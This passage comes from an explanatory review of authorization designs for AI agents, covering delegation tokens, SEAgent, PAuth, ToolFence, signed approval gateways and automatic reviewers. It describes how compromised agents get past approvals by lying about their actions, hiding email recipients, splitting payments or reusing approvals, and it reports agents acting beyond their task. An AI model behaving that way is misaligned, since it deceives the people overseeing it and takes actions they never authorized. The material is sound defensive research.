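3. The server issues a new token that names Dana as the person the work is for and the agent as the one doing it. The token covers only that ticket and expires after a few minutes.
4. If the support agent hands part of the work to a subagent, the server issues another token for the subagent, with the same permissions or fewer.

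If Rₖ is the set of permissions after hand-off *k*, every further hand-off should satisfy:

Rₖ₊₁ ⊆ Rₖ

The ticket system now receives Dana's identity in a form it can verify, so it can apply her limits as well as the agent's. But the standard doesn't guarantee that each token carries narrower permissions than the last, so the company has to configure its server to enforce that. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) compares several standards and rates token exchange as fully recording the chain of delegation but only partly ensuring that permissions narrow.

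#### What common software leaves out

Dantuluri and Sundi also examine the software that companies use to build agents. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model outputs, and ask whether the agent can still exceed its delegated authority. They consider four threats: an agent tricked into misusing its legitimate authority, a stolen token, an agent that gains permissions its task doesn't need, and a compromised subagent with too much access. They derive eight requirements from these threats, such as permissions that can only shrink, tokens that a thief can't use, and decisions made outside the model.

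By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight. The Model Context Protocol's authorization specification fully met one, short-lived credentials, and partly met five. It didn't make permissions shrink when one agent delegates to another.

These ratings rest on different kinds of evidence. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, but they only inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and only read the MCP specification. The MCP ratings are also uncertain because the same specification gets different marks on three of the eight requirements in their separate comparison of standards. The LangGraph result is better supported, since Mellafe Zuvic independently found in an audit that LangGraph doesn't check the values in a call by default.

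None of the nine standards that Dantuluri and Sundi compare covers all eight requirements. Token exchange records who delegated to whom, and DPoP ties a token to its holder, but neither standard does both. Macaroons, tokens to which any holder can add restrictions that nobody can remove, come close to Hardy's capabilities. According to Dantuluri and Sundi, there is no standard way to combine these parts when one agent delegates to another.

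They built a broker that does this in about 160 lines of code. It issues a narrower token at each hand-off and checks every tool call in about 2.6 microseconds. The broker blocked all four threats and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised subagent could carry out an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents passed along one broad token. The 1.5 mostly reflects how small the simulated tasks were, but the more useful result is that it stays the same however many systems the company connects.

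The broker depends on identifying each agent reliably. A stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the identity of the agent it belonged to. Dantuluri and Sundi haven't tested the broker with a live model or inside any of the four frameworks. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

#### A verified agent can still do the wrong thing

The broker limits a manipulated agent to the permissions in its token. If the token lets the agent send email, an attacker can still influence who receives it unless the token also restricts recipients. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports a related concern from Dominic Forrest of the identity company iProov, who told a 2026 conference that agents can show valid authentication even when nobody has verified the specific intent behind their actions.

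NIST doesn't treat identity as sufficient either. It published ten design principles in October 2026, after receiving more than 600 responses to the concept paper by Booth and colleagues. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, stopping a confused deputy takes a combination of delegation, least privilege, deterministic access decisions, and a policy kept separate from the agent's own decisions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

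In the decision rule, credentials help establish the rights of the user and the agent. The rights that the task needs are harder to establish, because users describe what they want, not which tool calls it will take. Three recent designs deal with this differently:

| Design | Where the limits come from | What happens if no rule covers a call |
|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | General rules about which kinds of tools may receive information from which sources | The call runs |
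| PAuth | A model's translation of the user's request into expected calls | The user decides |
| ToolFence | A model's list of permitted tools, effects, argument sources and numbers of uses | A second model decides |

### SEAgent: rules about the flow of information

SEAgent is the defense that *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* builds on its definition of escalation. If *q* is the user's request and T_q is the minimal set of actions needed for it, an action τ is an escalation when:

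τ ∉ T_q

T_q would be an ideal value for Rights(task), but the paper calls it "oracle-defined", which means that the definition assumes someone already knows the right answer. The needed steps are often unknown at the start, so SEAgent doesn't try to work out T_q. It uses mandatory access control, in which the system enforces general rules that the agent can't change:

1. Before the agent runs, each tool gets labels. They describe whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its output is trustworthy or private. Other agents and databases also get labels.
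2. During a task, SEAgent draws a graph of which users, agents, tools and databases have passed information to one another.
3. When the agent proposes a tool call, SEAgent compares the path that led to it with a list of policies. One policy blocks sensitive changes that follow from unverified outside content.
4. The most specific matching policy determines whether to block the call, allow it or ask the user. If no policy matches, the call goes ahead.

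Suppose a user installs a web search agent from an unverified supplier, and that agent asks the smart lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent has permission to open it, which makes it a potential confused deputy. SEAgent blocks the call because the call path begins with an unverified agent and ends at a highly sensitive tool, so it doesn't have to judge whether the message sounds suspicious.

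#### Results and cost

On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks hidden in tool results succeeded 39.1% of the time against an undefended agent and never against SEAgent. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, they succeeded up to 80% of the time against the undefended agent in the worst category, and again never against SEAgent. There is much less evidence for the defense against confused deputies, which the researchers demonstrated only on the smart lock example.

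The effect on task correctness was mixed. In one test, correctness fell from 79.3% to 71.3% on tasks with two tools but rose by about four percentage points on tasks with one tool or at least three. A second test included SEAgent's memory component, which clears the agent's context after each request and restores only the entries that seem relevant. Average correctness fell from 73.0% to 68.3%, and correctness on two-tool tasks fell from 74.4% to 50.0%. The paper describes this as no noticeable degradation, which is hard to accept for the two-tool tasks.

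SEAgent did better in tests with several agents, but the researchers had switched off its labels and policies for those tests. The results show that the memory component works well with several agents, but they don't show that the security rules can be added without hurting performance.

#### The work of writing policies

People often object that someone has to write rules of this kind for every tool and keep them up to date. SEAgent reduces this work by applying rules to tool labels, so the tests needed only four policies. The labels also take work, because people had to check and correct the ones a language model proposed for the 74 tools in AgentDojo and the tools in the other benchmarks.

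Labels can also force a choice between avoiding false alarms and keeping protection. In the first test of ordinary tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked two because the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labeled "unfiltered", before recording health data or booking an appointment. The researchers suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted, which would prevent these false alarms but also remove the protection against anyone who edits a page the agent reads.

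The four policies check the path of a call but mostly not its argument values. Suppose a homeowner asks an agent to give her daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message, and an attacker has added a different ID to that message. A call with the right ID follows the same path as a call with the wrong one, so a rule about paths either blocks both or allows both. SEAgent's policy language can check arguments, but somebody would have to write a rule that identifies the right value.

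SEAgent also doesn't protect against everything that its own definition of escalation covers. The researchers assume that agents stay within bounds unless an attacker manipulates them, but the experiments on authorization drift contradict this assumption. For example, the calendar invitations that Claude sent after Priya's poll were outside the minimal set, but SEAgent would have blocked them only if one of its policies happened to match.

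### PAuth: expected calls derived from the request

Sharma and colleagues try to derive the permitted calls from the user's own words, because ordinary OAuth permissions are too broad. An OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can add details such as a payment's amount and recipient, and NIST lists it among the standards that allow more precise permissions. But Sharma and colleagues point out that the extension needs exact values at authorization. If a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a credit card balance, nobody knows the amount until the agent looks up the balance.

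Their system, PAuth, puts a formula in the permission instead. Suppose the user asks the agent to check a Citi credit card balance and, if it is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from a Chase account:

1. The user signs the text of the request, so the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the request into a short program. It works only from the request and the descriptions of the available tools.
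3. Ordinary software extracts the part of the program that determines the calls this bank should expect. Chase expects a payment to the Citi card of balance ÷ 4, provided that the balance is over $1,000.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed envelope, a record that contains the value and how Citi produced it.
5. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, repeats the calculation and makes the payment.

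If the agent asks for $301 or names another recipient, Chase doesn't pay and asks the user whether to go ahead. The model's only role in the authorization is the translation in step 2. The later checks always give the same answer for the same input.

The envelopes show where an argument came from. Chase doesn't have to take the agent's word for the balance because Citi's signature supports it. In return, Chase receives the text of the request and learns how the user arrived at the amount.

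#### Complete requests and incomplete ones

Sharma and colleagues built a benchmark of 100 tasks, mostly adapted from AgentDojo, and 634 calls that departed from them. Some changed the amount or recipient, some used a tool the task didn't need, and others skipped a condition such as a budget limit. PAuth blocked all 634, meaning that it asked the user about each one, so the result assumes that the user would answer correctly.

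With the original wording, 71 of the 100 legitimate tasks ran without an extra question. The other 29 left something open or referred to information elsewhere. One asked the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to the "necessary channels", with the details in a message. After the researchers rewrote the tasks to include the missing details, all 100 ran without an extra question.

This partly answers the objection that the steps of a task are unknown at the start. PAuth can handle an unknown value if the user's request describes how to find it. In one task, a user asks the agent to refund $10 that a friend just sent, and the bank's rule requires the recipient to be the sender of the matching payment. But PAuth can't derive a step that the request doesn't imply. For example, Dana's question about her laptop doesn't specify which records might explain the delay.

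Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent first read the message, insert the colleague's name and address into the request, highlight them, and ask the user to sign the new version. But PAuth otherwise treats the agent as untrusted. If the message contains an attacker's address, the agent may copy it into the request, and the user will authorize it by signing unless they read carefully enough to notice.

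#### When the translation is wrong

A model that derives the rules can also make mistakes. Two authors inspected the rules GPT-4.1 derived from the complete requests and found them all correct. Three other models made no mistakes on smaller sets of tasks. The test conditions were favorable because the requests were mostly clear and all the necessary tools were available.

Sharma and colleagues argue that most errors would be harmless because PAuth refuses anything without a matching rule. A faulty rule would usually block a legitimate call and lead to an extra question. It would allow a harmful payment only if it happened to match the payment's exact recipient and amount.

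That argument works for random errors but is weaker if the agent and the server misunderstand a request in the same way, which seems quite possible if they run similar models. The agent's wrong call would then match the server's wrong rule, and neither would ask the user. The tests don't measure this, because Sharma and colleagues wrote the forbidden calls instead of collecting mistakes an agent made.

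The translation costs between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, depending on the model, and each server's operator has to pay for that server's translations. PAuth also doesn't stop an agent from repeating an authorized call in a different session. Sharma and colleagues leave it to the server to prevent this.

### ToolFence: arguments, effects and room for new steps

An agent often discovers what it needs to do only after it has started. If a user asks it to reply to an email with a certain file, the agent may have to search a shared drive first, although the request doesn't mention a search. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, let the agent gain permissions during a task, but only through a separate review:

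1. Before the task starts, a language model turns the user's request into a list of capabilities. It sees only the request and a reviewed description of each tool, so hostile text on a web page can't influence it.
2. Each capability names a tool, its effect (such as reading, sending a message or moving money), an acceptable source for each sensitive argument, and how often the agent may use it.
3. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary software looks for a matching capability, checks the values and the stage of the task, and confirms that the agent has uses left.
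4. If no capability covers the call, a second language model reviews the proposal. If it approves, the software adds a narrow capability for this task.
5. The agent proposes the call again, and the software repeats the check in step 3 before running it.

For a request to pay $100 to a named company, the capability contains:

- Tool: send money
- Effect: financial
- Recipient: must match the user's request
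- Amount: must match the user's request
- Uses: 1

An agent could not turn this into ten payments, because the first one uses up the capability.

An argument may also come from a tool result if the capability names the tool. If the user asks the agent to pay the recipient named in a certain bill, the software accepts an account number from the bill and refuses one from an unrelated email. This check confirms that the number came from the bill, but not that the bill is genuine.

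#### What each part contributes

With the model Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, ToolFence reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 21.2% to 0%. The agent completed 64.3% of ordinary tasks, down from 66.3% without the defense. CaMeL, a stricter design that plans the sequence of calls from the user's request, also stopped every attack but completed only 43.1% of ordinary tasks. On a sample of tasks, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent, and CaMeL took 12.95 times as long.

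Li and colleagues then removed parts of ToolFence to find out what each one does. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B on a benchmark that plants attacks in tool results and in the agent's memory:

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 45.4% | 40.1% |
| Complete ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% |
| Without checks on arguments | 24.0% | 45.0% |
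| Without new permissions during the task | 4.8% | 35.8% |
| A model judges every call instead | 7.0% | 42.0% |

When the check covered the tool and its effect but not the arguments, almost five times as many attacks got through. This supports including the origin of arguments in the decision rule, since an attacker may only need to change the recipient of a payment the user asked for. Fixing the permissions at the start gave slightly better security, but the agent then completed fewer tasks than with no defense. The objection that nobody knows all the steps in advance therefore holds in practice, at least on this benchmark.

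In a further test, a permission that named only the tool would have allowed 89% of 285 unauthorized proposals. Adding the source of the arguments, the stage of the task and the number of uses to the permission reduced that share to under 2%, and the software still allowed all 227 legitimate proposals. The stage and the number of uses accounted for most of the improvement, but the researchers had deliberately added violations of these two kinds.

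#### What still gets through

ToolFence did much worse against long attacks, in which an attacker spreads misleading information across several records that the agent reads during a task. These attacks succeeded 29.4% of the time with Qwen3-max (down from 76.3% without a defense) and 38.3% of the time with Llama-3.3-70B. Li and colleagues explain that the scattered records can make a harmful action look necessary to the task, so the reviewing model may approve a permission that is too broad. Letting a model add permissions keeps the agent useful but gives an attacker another model to manipulate.

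The user's request can also be wrong. All five unauthorized proposals that passed all the checks came from one banking task, in which the request itself gave the attacker's account as that of the user's new landlord. ToolFence correctly established that the account number came from the user. PAuth would have the same problem because it also judges every later call against the signed request. Neither system can determine from the request alone whether someone deceived the user who wrote it.

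## When a person has to approve a step

A company may want a person to review certain steps before they happen, even when every automatic check passes. In step-up authorization, routine steps run under the agent's existing permissions, while a step above some threshold waits for a new approval from an authenticated person. Banks do this when they require a logged-in customer to confirm a large transfer on their phone.

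At Dana's company, the agent can read her laptop ticket without asking anyone, but it needs the IT manager's approval before adding her to an access group. A chat message saying that the manager agrees isn't enough, because Dana could have written it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a case from *Agents of Chaos* in which an agent asked for confirmation twice before a destructive reset, and both answers came from the non-owner who had requested it.

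### Which steps should wait

Irreversible effects are the clearest candidates. They include permanent deletions, many payments, and disclosures outside the organization.

Changes to permissions and recovery details may be easy to reverse, but they weaken every later check. Dana's new group membership and the Instagram attackers' new email addresses both had this effect. A request to approve a change to recovery details should go to an address or device the owner had already registered.

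*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform whose agents can edit files in the user's project directories without asking. They always need approval to write anywhere else in the home directory, because such a write could change their own permissions. They also need approval to submit a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

Software practitioners surveyed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reported similar limits. Most said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or administrator rights (56.1%). Only 23.4% ruled out deletion entirely, though 69.2% were less willing to allow it than other actions.

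### Approving the effect instead of the description

Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that then runs. Many approval prompts fail because the agent writes the text that the person reads.

In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The compromised agent blind-copies another address and omits the blind copy from its description of the email. The researchers showed this description to 15 current language models acting as approvers, and all 15 approved the email. All 15 refused when they saw a card that listed the actual recipients.

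The researchers built a gateway, a program on a separate machine that every consequential tool call must pass through. It works as follows:

1. The agent sends a tool call. The gateway converts it into a standard record, Δ, of the tool, the arguments, the recipients and the session.
2. If the company's policy requires approval, the gateway stores the record and gives the agent only a reference number.
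3. The gateway displays a card on the approver's phone, built from the record. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
4. If the person approves, a passkey on the phone (a cryptographic key that stays on the device) signs a fingerprint of the record, *h* = H(Δ).
5. The agent repeats its request with the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used and runs the stored call.

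If the agent submits a changed call, Δ′, the gateway runs nothing unless:

H(Δ′) = *h*

Changing a single argument changes the fingerprint. The document service in Shi and Mou's competition lacked this comparison.

Kodathala and colleagues tested eight common agent software packages and found that in four of them, an action could change after a person had approved it. They were able to test repeated requests in seven of the packages, and none of those limited how many an agent could make.

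Showing the exact call also doesn't always show its effect. A command that runs a script looks the same whether the script deletes temporary files or the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that first runs each command in an isolated environment, reports what it did, and then keeps or discards the result. In tests where the harm lay inside a tool that the command started, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% under six existing systems. A language model decided whether to keep each result, but a person could read the same kind of report. The method can't undo an email or a payment, so the environment has no outside network access.

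### What each safeguard stopped

Kodathala and colleagues ran scripted attacks in which a compromised agent tried to get past the approval. These are the success rates with and without the relevant safeguard:

| What the agent did | Safeguard | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the arguments after approval | Approval tied to the exact call | 100% | 0% |
| Used one approval for two payments | Single use | 100% | 0% |
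| Described one email and sent another | Card built from the call | 100% | 10% |
| Split a large payment into small ones | Limit on totals over a window | 100% | 0% |
| Made up to 30 different harmful requests | Limits on requests | 100% | 45–60% |

The approver was a simulation, not a real person, and the researchers chose how likely it was to overlook each kind of discrepancy. The zeros for changed arguments and reused approvals don't depend on those probabilities, because the gateway refuses such calls whatever the approver notices. The 10% and 45–60% figures do depend on them, so they are weak evidence of how often real people would be fooled.

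The table omits forged identity because the design already implies that it succeeds without a safeguard. An impostor who can write in the agent's chat can also type the "yes" that approves a request. They can't give an approval that has to come from the owner's phone, although the owner could still approve the request by mistake. If the account has no passkey yet, an impostor could register one on their own phone and approve their own requests. The gateway therefore requires a one-time code for the first registration and delivers it where the agent can't read it.

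The limit on totals addresses payments that each stay below the approval threshold. By default, the gateway counts everything a user's agent does except reading, and requires a new approval when the agent exceeds five actions or $200 within ten minutes, even if a person has already approved similar payments. The first few payments can still go through, and so can one $50 payment every ten minutes. A company that wants to control monthly spending also needs a limit over a longer period.

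Repeated requests were the hardest to stop. The gateway allows one waiting request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals, but an attacker needs only one mistaken approval. Lower limits would give approvers fewer chances to make a mistake but would delay legitimate work.

A trusted card also helps only if the approver relies on it. In a separate test by Kodathala and colleagues on AgentDojo tasks, the agent lied about its actions. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the approver saw the agent's description and 3% when the approver saw the trusted card. But when a simulated approver believed the agent's explanation, the card helped only if the researchers removed that explanation.

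The separate phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted card on the agent's own computer. However, none of the experiments included an attacker who controlled that computer's display, which is when a phone should help most.

Some attacks never reached the approver. An agent that falsely claimed a user had asked it to save something to memory succeeded under every design, because the policy allowed the write without approval.

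### How closely people read the requests

The safeguards above can guarantee that the person is shown accurate information, but not that they read it. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as requests accumulate.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure had risen to 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections may reflect taste more than safety, but they show that people don't approve everything automatically.

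Anthropic also measured attention directly, using a research vendor that gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user, but low stakes alone wouldn't explain why refusals fell as prompts accumulated. Anthropic also published the study to support a change to its product.

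Surveys also find that many people do not review requests closely. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so.

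In that survey, developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many incidents they heard about and how many prompts they faced.

Approval prompts are partly to blame. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Frequent prompts also lead people to switch the checks off. Of the 290 incident reports analyzed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved actions that users had set the software to approve automatically.

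### Asking every time or only after a refusal

Coding agents increasingly replace the person with an automatic reviewer, a second model that judges each risky action. The person has to decide only if the reviewer refuses and the agent can't find another way. Claude Code has done this by default on several plans since August 2026.

Automatic review greatly reduces interruptions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an example from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer route in four cases and asked the user in three. Asking the user about every action outside the sandbox would have meant 720 interruptions instead of three.

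The automatic reviewer was also much better than the testers at catching Anthropic's planted commands, blocking 937 of the 1,053 (89%). In practice, the gap is smaller for someone who reads carefully. An earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as permission for it. The user would know whether they had meant to give permission. Anthropic therefore advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

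Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared the approaches with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group set its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action:

| | Asked every time | Asked after automatic review | Set their own rules |
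|---|---|---|---|
| Average prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Asking every time blocked slightly more than asking after automatic review, but with 34 and 44 people in those groups, the difference could easily be due to chance. The session was too short to produce the fatigue of a working day. People who set their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

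A correct warning may not be enough. In the group with automatic review, the reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who still approved 46% of them.

Anthropic's experiment points to the same problem. Only 137 of the 1,053 planted commands were refused by both the tester and the automatic reviewer. If every automatic refusal had gone to the tester for a final decision, and the tester had been no more attentive than before, only those 137 would have stayed blocked. Automatic review therefore helps mainly when a refusal stands unless someone makes a deliberate effort to override it.

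Current products partly work this way. Claude Code normally returns a refusal to the agent and goes back to manual approval only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. In Codex, a user can override a refusal, but OpenAI limits this to one retry of the exact action, so the override doesn't become a general permission.

Neither product's reviewer solves Dana's case. Both rely on what the user asked for and assume the user has authority over the resources involved. Trębacz and colleagues say their reviewer approves some risky actions because the user explicitly requested them. Dana explicitly requests the group change, but only the manager can authorize it.

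For an agent that serves many people, it seems best to have an authenticated person with the relevant authority approve a short, fixed list of steps and to leave the rest to automatic checks. If the list is too long, people stop reading the requests. In a simulation by Kodathala and colleagues that assumed approvers grow tired, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked for approval of everything and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Most of that 31% came from actions that no longer required approval, so leaving the wrong steps off the list can cancel the benefit of asking less often.

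A company can check whether its own approvers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how quickly they respond and how often they reject or edit requests. It also suggests occasionally giving approvers a proposal with a serious error, while software blocks the action whatever they decide.
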